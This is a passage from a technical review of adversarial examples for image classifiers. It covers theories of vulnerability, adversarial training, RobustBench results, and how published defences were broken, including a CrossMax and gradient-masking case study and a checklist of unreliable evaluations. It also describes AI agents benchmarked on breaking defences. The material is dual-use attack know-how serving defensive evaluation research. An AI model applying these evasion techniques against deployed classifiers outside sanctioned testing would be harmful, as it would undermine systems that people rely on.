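With $\epsilon = 2$ and $U$ equal to a million, the probability is at least 72%. But $U$ can be far larger for real photographs. If a class of CIFAR-10 images filled half the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values, $U$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the bound would give no information until $\epsilon$ reached about 26, which is more than the distance between two images of random noise (about 23). The theorem is correct, but it is informative only for data much more spread out than photographs seem to be.

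*Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator makes each image from a short list of $d$ normally distributed random numbers. If changing the list by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most $L$, and no class makes up more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images are within $2L$ of another generated image with a different label. Two random lists of 100 numbers are about 14 apart, so if the generator stretches all directions equally, the images made from them are about $14L$ apart, much farther than $2L$.

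This bound also applies to people, because a person labelling images is a classifier. The nearby image with a different label may really show a different object. The theorem therefore limits how robust any labelling can be to changes that stay within the generator's images, but it cannot explain why a network errs on images that people label correctly.

### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a classifier may have to choose between robustness and accuracy. They assumed that some evidence about the class is strong but imperfect, that much more evidence is spread over many weak features, and that an attacker can reverse these weak features while staying within the limit on the size of the change.

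A classifier could average 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. One feature alone identifies the class 51.2% of the time. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and it identifies the class 99.87% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the mean of the average moves to three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%.

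The example also has one strong feature that gives the right class 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error rate of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$ in this example. At 99.87% clean accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed about 2.5%. More training data does not help, because the weak features do predict the class and ordinary training uses them to improve clean accuracy.

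The conflict arises because the two classes overlap after the attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that natural image classes may be far enough apart to avoid this overlap. They measured the L-infinity distance between images with different labels. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair was 0.212 apart, or 54 steps on the 8-bit scale. Changing each pixel by up to eight steps in both images could close the gap by only 16. They proved that when classes are separated like this, some smooth function is both accurate and robust.

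The proof builds that function from the distance to each class's complete set of possible images, which nobody has. A classifier that labels each photograph by its nearest training image gives the same answer when a training image is slightly perturbed, but it labels new photographs poorly. The measurements are therefore evidence against a conflict between accuracy and robustness inherent in the data, but they don't show whether any practical training method can avoid that conflict.

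### Predictive patterns that people do not use

The weak features in that example are useful to a classifier and easy for an attacker to reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that real photographs contain many such patterns, the non-robust features also discussed under theories of transfer. Networks learn whatever predicts the label, including patterns that mean nothing to people. A perturbation that reverses these patterns changes the network's answer but not a person's.

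They tested this by training a network on labels that looked wrong to people. For each training image, they chose a new label at random, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label, and stored the altered image under the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

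The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. In a stricter version, all images in a class got the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a horse. The visible content of the training images was now consistently matched with the wrong class, yet accuracy on unaltered photographs was 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained something that helps to identify real members of the new class.

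Several researchers replied in a 2019 discussion of the paper in the journal *Distill*. Gabriel Goh showed that some patterns visible to people had leaked into the perturbations in the random version, and that these alone could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, but found no such leak in the stricter version. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's errors on unaltered images, so the relabelled training may work partly by copying the first network. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learned nothing about the original classes, which suggests that some adversarial examples are only faults of one network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues accepted that such faults exist. Their experiment shows that predictive patterns can cause adversarial examples, but it does not show that they cause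 all of them.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed adversarial training to make face classifiers rely more on non-robust features. The classifiers remained accurate but became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. An attack designed to reconstruct recognisable faces from the network succeeded 6.5% of the time, down from 84%. These results would be expected if classifiers can be accurate while relying largely on patterns that have little visual meaning for people.

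### Too little data or too few parameters

Training might miss a robust classifier that exists because it has too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this can happen in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using two classes of normally distributed points with opposite means. When the noise is large enough, one training example is sufficient for an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions.

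A classifier trained on too few examples can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail when they are changed slightly. Suppose the data have 10,000 dimensions, the two class means are 1 and −1 in every coordinate, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier that uses a single training example as its weights labels more than 99.9% of new points correctly, because the noise in the weights largely cancels when the classifier adds up its score. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.25 can choose the direction of each change so that the noise in the weights adds to the attack's effect instead of cancelling. This reduces accuracy to about 47%. Averaging 100 training examples removes most of the noise from the weights, and the same attack then causes almost no errors.

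The number of training examples required depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is again enough for a second model, whose coordinates take only two values, if the classifier first rounds each coordinate. Handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, resemble this model more than colour photographs do.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, made a similar argument about the size of the network. They assumed that the labels contain some noise, that the network fits the training labels more closely than the noise warrants, and that the inputs come from a mixture of distributions with the same concentration property as the sphere. For $n$ training images with $d$ values each and a network with $p$ parameters, the steepest slope of the network's output is then at least of the order of

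$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

CIFAR-10 has $n$ = 50,000 training images of $d$ = 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 1.5 million parameters must have a slope of about 10 somewhere, and a network needs about 154 million parameters to keep its slope near 1 everywhere. The required number of parameters would be smaller if the effective dimension of photographs is lower than the pixel count. Having enough parameters is necessary for smoothness but does not guarantee that a network is robust, and a steep slope somewhere may not be near a test image.

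### The inputs that a network is confident about

The theorems about spheres and cubes depend on the dimension of the space or of the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead measured the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold. They argue that this set extends in so many directions that it passes close to every image, including images of other classes.

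They began with random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a confidence above 90%. After doing this many times, they measured how many directions the resulting inputs varied in. One measure, the participation ratio, is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal direction. Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 2, while 1, 0.1 and 0 give 1.2. A second measure compares each input's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It gives too low a number when the samples are few, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound for networks.

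| Inputs | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 0% robust accuracy | About 3,060 of 3,072 | At least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested | About 250 | About 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | About 20 | Not reported |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Over 130,000 of 150,528 | Not reported |

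To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a cube with $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2 ,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a squared distance of 1/6 on average, and each such direction adds that much. With $D = 3072$, an ellipsoid of 20 dimensions is at a squared distance of about 509. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, the figure fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. (The formula gives only about 11 there, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so ignores its short axes.)

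A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of at most 1.7. The model shows how distance can shrink as dimension rises, but it does not by itself predict that attacks within the usual budget will succeed.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. In networks with higher robust accuracy, the inputs that the network classified confidently had lower dimension, and random noise had to be changed more before the network classified it confidently. The distances were slightly shorter when the starting point was a photograph, but they followed the same pattern, and ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Most of the confidently classified inputs looked like noise to people, even for a network with 43% robust accuracy. For a network with 71% robust accuracy,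 some were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, and the dimensions of these classes, measured by participation ratio, were 80 to 140.

The same gap appears in CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. At full resolution, the set of images with a similarity above 0.6 to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000, against about 20 for real photographs of such scenes. A string of meaningless letters gave a similarly high ratio. In a version restricted to 32 by 32 pixels, the ratios were about 2,650 for "cat" and "truck", against 10 and 11 for photographs. However, real photographs usually score only about 0.3 against simple phrases, so the measured set leaves out ordinary photographs of a bedroom.

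The correlation does not establish a cause. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks to lower the dimension of its confident inputs, and most of the robust ones had undergone adversarial training, which could change dimension and robustness separately. The measurement method may also produce part of the correlation. Random noise varies in almost all of its 3,072 directions. If a tiny change to the noise is enough to make a network classify it confidently, the resulting inputs will keep nearly all of that variation. The high dimension and the short distance may then both result from the network's sensitivity to small changes.

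The 90% confidence threshold is another complication. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they label correctly, so the threshold is much stricter for them than for ordinary networks. A direct test would lower the dimension without adversarial training and then measure robust accuracy with a strong attack.

### Features that share directions

A layer with 500 neurons can represent at most 500 features, such as stripes or wheels, if each has a direction at right angles to all the others. It can represent more if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes little interference when only a few features are active at once.

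Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1, and the network ignores any "cat" signal below 0.4. A photograph that activates three of them at a strength of 1 adds 0.3 to the "cat" signal, which the network ignores. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.05 adds 0.5, and the network detects a cat. On this account, adversarial examples work by activating features in combinations that photographs never produce.

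In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the proposal on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons and then recover them. The networks stored more features when the features were rarer, and vulnerability mostly rose with the number stored. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when features settled into pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored.

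For real images, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity with a few learned directions at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately, which may mean that those networks store fewer overlapping features. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows a ResNet-18's true features, and Gorton and Lewis could not change the overlap directly.

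*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) derives the form an attack should take if overlap between features is responsible. In a linear network that compresses the image with a matrix $E$ and then scores each class along a direction $w$, the best L2 perturbation from class $a$ to class $b$ is proportional to $E^{\top}(w_b - w_a)$. In small synthetic networks, perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. Attacks transferred 5% of the time between networks with different feature arrangements and 98% of the time when the data forced the networks into the same arrangement. When there was room for every class to have its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

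The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers and measured how well the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of two neurons but only 0.16 with ten. Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that robust accuracy in these experiments stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. Overlap between the final class directions therefore cannot be the main reason the wider networks are vulnerable, although overlap in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but has not been shown to be necessary.

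Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training does not always reduce overlap, as it should if overlap were the general cause. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activity was spread over an autoencoder's directions. Four directions count as four features if they are equally active, but as about 1.2 if one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each. Adversarial training raised this number up to twofold on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones. Networks seem to add features when they become robust if they have spare capacity, and to drop some if they don't. The count depends on the quality of the autoencoder, so it is more useful for comparisons than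 for establishing how many features a network has.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, linked this account to non-robust features. Elimadi gave a small network 30 features with large values and 70 with values one thirtieth as large, which an attacker could easily overwhelm. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. The set-up nearly guarantees this result, since the weak features contribute little to the network's task and keeping them hurts its performance under attack. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features.

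### Where the explanations agree and differ

Most of these explanations describe different parts of one process. Photographs may contain weak predictive patterns, a network may store them in overlapping directions, and the boundary it learns may then tilt towards the data. Such a network can still be almost linear near any image, which lets an attacker find the tilt from the gradient. Too little data or too few parameters would make all of this worse. However, if hashes that involve no training are also sensitive to small changes, learned patterns cannot fully explain that sensitivity.

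The disagreements are about which part matters most, and about what would happen if someone changed that part alone.

| Change | One prediction | A different prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the images without adding detail | A smaller change per pixel is enough (simple count of dimensions) | The change per pixel stays the same (tilted boundaries) |
| Collect unlimited training data | Robustness improves at no cost to accuracy (sample size) | The conflict remains (overlapping weak features) |
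| Give every feature its own direction | Adversarial examples become rare (shared directions) | They remain while the features themselves are easy to reverse (non-robust features) |
| Lower the dimension of confident inputs directly | Robust accuracy rises (perceptual manifolds) | It need not rise if dimension is only a symptom |

The results with enlarged digits support the second prediction in the first row, at least for linear classifiers. For the third row, results from the synthetic networks support the explanation based on shared directions, but the vision transformers stayed vulnerable with one neuron per class. The separation measured on CIFAR-10 only suggests that more photographs could help, and nobody can collect an unlimited number. The last change would be the most informative test of the newest theory, and Salvatore and colleagues propose it as a goal for future training methods.

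## Tests of defended classifiers

The designers of a new defence usually attack it themselves, find few adversarial examples and publish a high robust accuracy. Other researchers then typically attack it harder and report a lower figure. If both groups tested the same network with the same limit on changes to the input, the lower figure replaces the higher one, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, observe that stronger attacks have broken almost all published defences. Adversarial training is the notable exception among defences without a mathematical proof of robustness.

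### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done its worst to each image:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Bigr].$$

Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so each round of training approximates it:

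1. The program takes a batch of labelled images and moves each to a random point within the budget.
2. With the weights fixed, it runs projected gradient descent to raise the loss. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. With the altered images fixed and their original labels kept, it changes the weights to lower the loss.

The next batch gets new perturbations, made against the updated network. Generating these perturbations takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the computation in forward passes, each of which computes the network's output once. An ordinary training round takes about 3 passes per image. In their version of adversarial training, the attack takes 21. The weight update takes another 6, partly because the loss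 compares the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered images. The total is 27 passes, about nine times as many as in ordinary training.

Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy. The earlier example with 10,000 weak features and one strong one shows why. One unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.03 to the average score for the right class, but subtracts 0.03 when an attacker shifts the feature by 0.06. If the strong feature is always 1 or −1, one unit of weight on it adds 0.9 without an attack and 0.84 under the same attack. Adversarial training therefore moves the weight to the strong feature, and clean accuracy falls from 99.87% to 95%.

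In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss by comparing 186 robust networks listed on RobustBench with ordinary networks. Where figures existed for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, the robust one was less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.9 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 8.5 for ImageNet, under L-infinity budgets. The gap was 14.0 points for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, though only ten networks had an exact match. The figures for ordinary networks came from other people's training runs, and some of the robust networks had extra training data, so the averages may understate how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy.

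### The leaders

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 is still a useful reference point. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the strongest networks since then, along with ordinary networks for comparison.

| Network | Images and L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
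| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Swin-L trained with the MIMIR method, 2023 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel catalogued in July 2026 end in 2024, so either progress on this leaderboard has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting to it. Bunzel lists a network called MeanSparse as the CIFAR-10 leader, with 75.3%, but it is second in RobustBench's own table, with 73.1%. The scores probably differ because Bunzel used the AutoAttack score, which RobustBench replaces when someone finds a stronger attack.

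The ranking also depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L-infinity budget on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places.

### More images and larger networks

Training data explains much of the improvement since 2017. The RobustBench tables allow a rough comparison of two sizes of the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers are depth and width). The figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

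| Training images | Year | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | Not listed | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and extra photographs | 2020 | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 2021 | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and images from better generators | 2023 | 67.3% | 70.7% |

Extra photographs raised the larger network's robust accuracy by almost nine points, which fits the theory that robust classifiers need more training examples than merely accurate ones. Generated images helped about as much as real ones. Better generators added another four or five points, though part of that gain came from changes in training methods between 2020 and 2023. The larger network was about three points ahead of the smaller one in each row.

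Bartoldson and colleagues studied these factors more systematically. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, in more than 230 runs. They then fitted formulas for the loss after training. For generated images as good as real ones, one of these is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but $E$ remains however much anyone spends.

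According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the compute used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute on more images, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. The new record of 73.7% came from a larger training run, which used about 300 million different generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

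They also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

To find out why there might be a ceiling, the researchers had three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, label the 2,629 altered test images that the best network got wrong. Average human accuracy was 90.5%, assuming people would correctly label the other 7,371 images, as the network had. The researchers counted an image as invalid unless at least two of the four labellers gave the original label or one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, as if the attack had changed the object shown. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy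 to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

Some altered images plausibly no longer deserve their labels, since perturbations made on robust networks also changed what people saw in the experiments with animal photographs. The figure of 90% is much less certain. One estimate extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude of compute, and the other depends on three people who knew the purpose of the study. They were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the unaltered versions of the same images but still made errors, so some of the 10% shortfall comes from small photographs that are hard to label even when unaltered.

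### Hiding gradients without removing errors

A defence can stop an attack from working without making the classifier more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest step of the 8-bit scale before the image is classified. Ordinary image files already contain only whole steps, so the rounding does not change them. The defended classifier therefore labels every such file as it did before, including adversarial examples saved in this format.

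When a classifier rounds pixel values before processing an image, its gradient with respect to the original pixels is zero almost everywhere, because rounding removes tiny changes. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, so the classifier appears highly robust in the test. An attacker can get round this by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, using it to alter the image, and submitting the altered image to the real classifier.

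Researchers call this effect gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Random changes to the input or very confident outputs can cause it. It can be hard to spot in a design. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in a network made entirely of smooth components after a small convolutional network was added in front. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues that found masking even in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, at certain training settings.

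### Three rounds of re-testing

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences from a single conference, six of them completely, and traced all seven failures to hidden gradients. Later designers knew about this problem and often tried to design attacks against their own defences, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks that broke thirteen more. The researchers chose those thirteen as teaching cases, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general.

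The researchers studied each defence, guessed where its evaluation was weak and built an attack to test the guess. One defence combined several networks and changed only the training objective, so nothing in its design suggested that it hid gradients. The original evaluation used many attacks, but they were too similar. The researchers proposed running projected gradient descent for longer and adding a very different attack, which starts from an image with the wrong label and follows the decision boundary.

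AutoAttack made it possible to test many defences without this individual work. In the re-test described earlier, it lowered the published robust accuracy of all but one of 49 networks, and of eight by more than 30 points, according to Khan and colleagues. An early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists four defences with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and zero. By contrast, an adversarially trained network from 2020 had a published robust accuracy of 58% and scored 53.4% under AutoAttack.

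### One defence and its re-test

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye. The network receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, earlier layers often still classify it as a dog. The defence therefore combines predictions from many layers with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer.

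Suppose an attacker has badly fooled the third of three layers, so that the layers give "dog" and "cat" the scores (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 20). Averaging gives "dog" 3 and "cat" 7.7, so "cat" would win. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which leaves (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining value for each label, which is zero for both here. In one version, it then takes the median for each label, which is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat", so the answer is still "dog".

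Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%, above the best results at the time. They also argued that the network was robust because perturbations made against it looked to people like the target class. Perturbations against robust networks often look this way, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network with this property will usually be robust.

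Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and got slightly lower figures than the paper reported. Before building a new attack, they checked the original test in two ways. First, they plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes, mostly caused by the random changes to the input. Second, they rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

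CrossMax was part of the problem. In the example above, the result for "cat" depends only on the second layer. Raising the first layer's value from −4 to −3 brings the attack closer to success but does not change the output, so the gradient for that value is zero. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, made adversarial examples on that version and tested them on the real defence. They also averaged each gradient over many random draws.

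| Attack (L-infinity budget 8/255) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, a different loss and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The test used only 100 images, but that is enough to establish a fall in robust accuracy from 62% to 11%. It covered the version without adversarial training, because the code and networks for the stronger version were not public. The table shows a gradual decline in which no step required a new idea, and a designer who had stopped at any row would have published a figure that was too high. The network still had readable perturbations at 11% robust accuracy, so they are poor evidence of robustness.

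The first version of the attackers' report contained wrong results because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the bug. The corrected attack saves its altered images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence.

### Purification and other random defences

Another defence, called purification, uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The defender adds noise to the incoming image to try to drown out any perturbation, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The best-known version, DiffPure, has a robust accuracy of 71.3% on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*.

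A random defence can give the same image different labels on different runs, so its robust accuracy depends on how the runs are counted. Suppose a purified classifier labels each altered image correctly on 80% of runs. With one run per image, its robust accuracy is 80%. If an attacker can submit each image eleven times and needs only one error, robust accuracy falls to 9%. If the defender instead takes a majority vote over eleven runs, it rises to 99%. A report on a random defence therefore has to state which rule it used.

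The other dispute is over the attacker's gradient. According to Talluri's summary, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had approximated the gradient through the diffusion steps and used too few random draws. With correct gradients and enough draws, purification's robustness collapsed, even with majority voting. Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. DiffPure's 71.3% therefore looks much too high.

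Averaging gradients over several random draws reduces the noise by the square root of the number of draws, so 20 draws reduce it about 4.5-fold and 100 draws tenfold. Talluri recommends at least 50. In the re-test of the multi-resolution defence, accuracy fell until about 100 draws, then levelled off. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* found that projected gradient descent worked even without averaging when a defence picked at random among similar networks, because one perturbation fooled them all. That attack failed when the networks were more varied, but AutoAttack remained effective.

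A claim made by Habibi and colleagues in September 2026 is hard to judge for the same reasons. They built a network whose units start in a random state and behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards a common rhythm. They first trained it to predict one altered view of an image from another. Without adversarial training or purification, it reached 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on CIFAR-100 under a version of AutoAttack for random defences. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the best on the RobustBench leaderboard, but RobustBench does not accept random defences without a proof, and Habibi and colleagues do not treat the two figures as directly comparable.

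The defence's designers ran more checks than many earlier designers, including longer attacks, Square Attack and examples transferred from another network. But their main test used 20 draws per gradient, and they attacked their own defence. The record of similar claims suggests waiting for an attack by someone else before accepting this claim. That attack could start with the version that has a fixed starting state, since it removes the randomness.

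### Attacks that the training did not include

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of perturbation. A network trained against faint changes across the whole image may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot or warps the image slightly. Scionis and colleagues note that current leaderboards do not cover changes concentrated in a few pixels.

An average over attack types can hide such failures. If a network classifies 60% of images correctly under one attack and 40% under another, its average accuracy is 50%. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image. The network then classifies at most 40% of the images correctly, and none if the 60% and the 40% have no images in common.

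In 2023, Dai and colleagues used MultiRobustBench to test 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that the networks did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 networks, worst-case robust accuracy was 23.5 points below average robust accuracy. Dai and colleagues later developed a way to add new attack types to a network's training over time while keeping most of its robustness to old ones. This helps only with attacks the defender already knows about, so a leaderboard figure for one norm is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who isn't limited to that norm.

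### Signs of an unreliable test

Most of the failures above left traces in the original experiments. The checks in this table are cheap compared with training a network.

| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack finds errors that a many-step attack misses | Run both at the same budget. The longer attack should do better, and if it does not, the gradient is probably misleading. |
| Only gradient attacks appear in the results | Add Square Attack and examples transferred from an undefended network. Neither should beat a good gradient attack. |
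| Accuracy stays high as the budget grows | Raise the L-infinity budget to half the pixel range. The attacker can then turn every image the same grey, so accuracy must fall to chance. |
| The design includes rounding, sorting or another step with flat stretches | Replace the step with a smooth one, attack that version and test the results on the real defence. |
| The defence is random and the attack uses few draws | Increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. |
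| The attacks are numerous but similar | Add a different kind of search, and restart each attack from several random points. Restarts alone can raise the success rate by 10% or more. |
| Nobody knows whether the attack can find errors that exist | Rebuild the last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, and count how many the attack misses. |
| The attack succeeds surprisingly well | Save the altered images and measure the perturbations with a separate program. |

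RobustBench avoids some of these problems by restricting what it accepts. A network must have gradients that are generally nonzero, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. These rules make AutoAttack more trustworthy on the leaderboard than it was on the multi-resolution defence, which breaks the second rule. Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks, so even permitted entries benefit from further tests.

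### Evaluation by AI agents

Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defence now mostly means applying known techniques rigorously until one works. This work suits an AI agent, and success is easy to verify. Carlini and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 with AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark in which a language model receives the code of a defence and must produce adversarial examples.

Talluri reports that the best agent broke 75% of the defences written as clean exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. An agent built on a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in original code. Talluri attributes the gap to the complicated libraries and conflicting software versions in real research code. If that is right, the obstacle was largely software engineering rather than knowledge of attacks, and an agent that is better at working with unfamiliar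 code should break more of these defences. The tests used language models from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents could do by late 2026.

Talluri's own software is more limited. It chooses among more than 50 existing attacks, records which ones worked, and checks for hidden gradients before starting a computationally intensive run. On CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, 92% of its warnings about hidden gradients were correct. Such a tool can automate much of what the table above lists, but the decisive step against the multi-resolution defence required someone to read the design, notice that one component was blocking the gradient, and replace it.

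## Attack experiments on perceptual hashes

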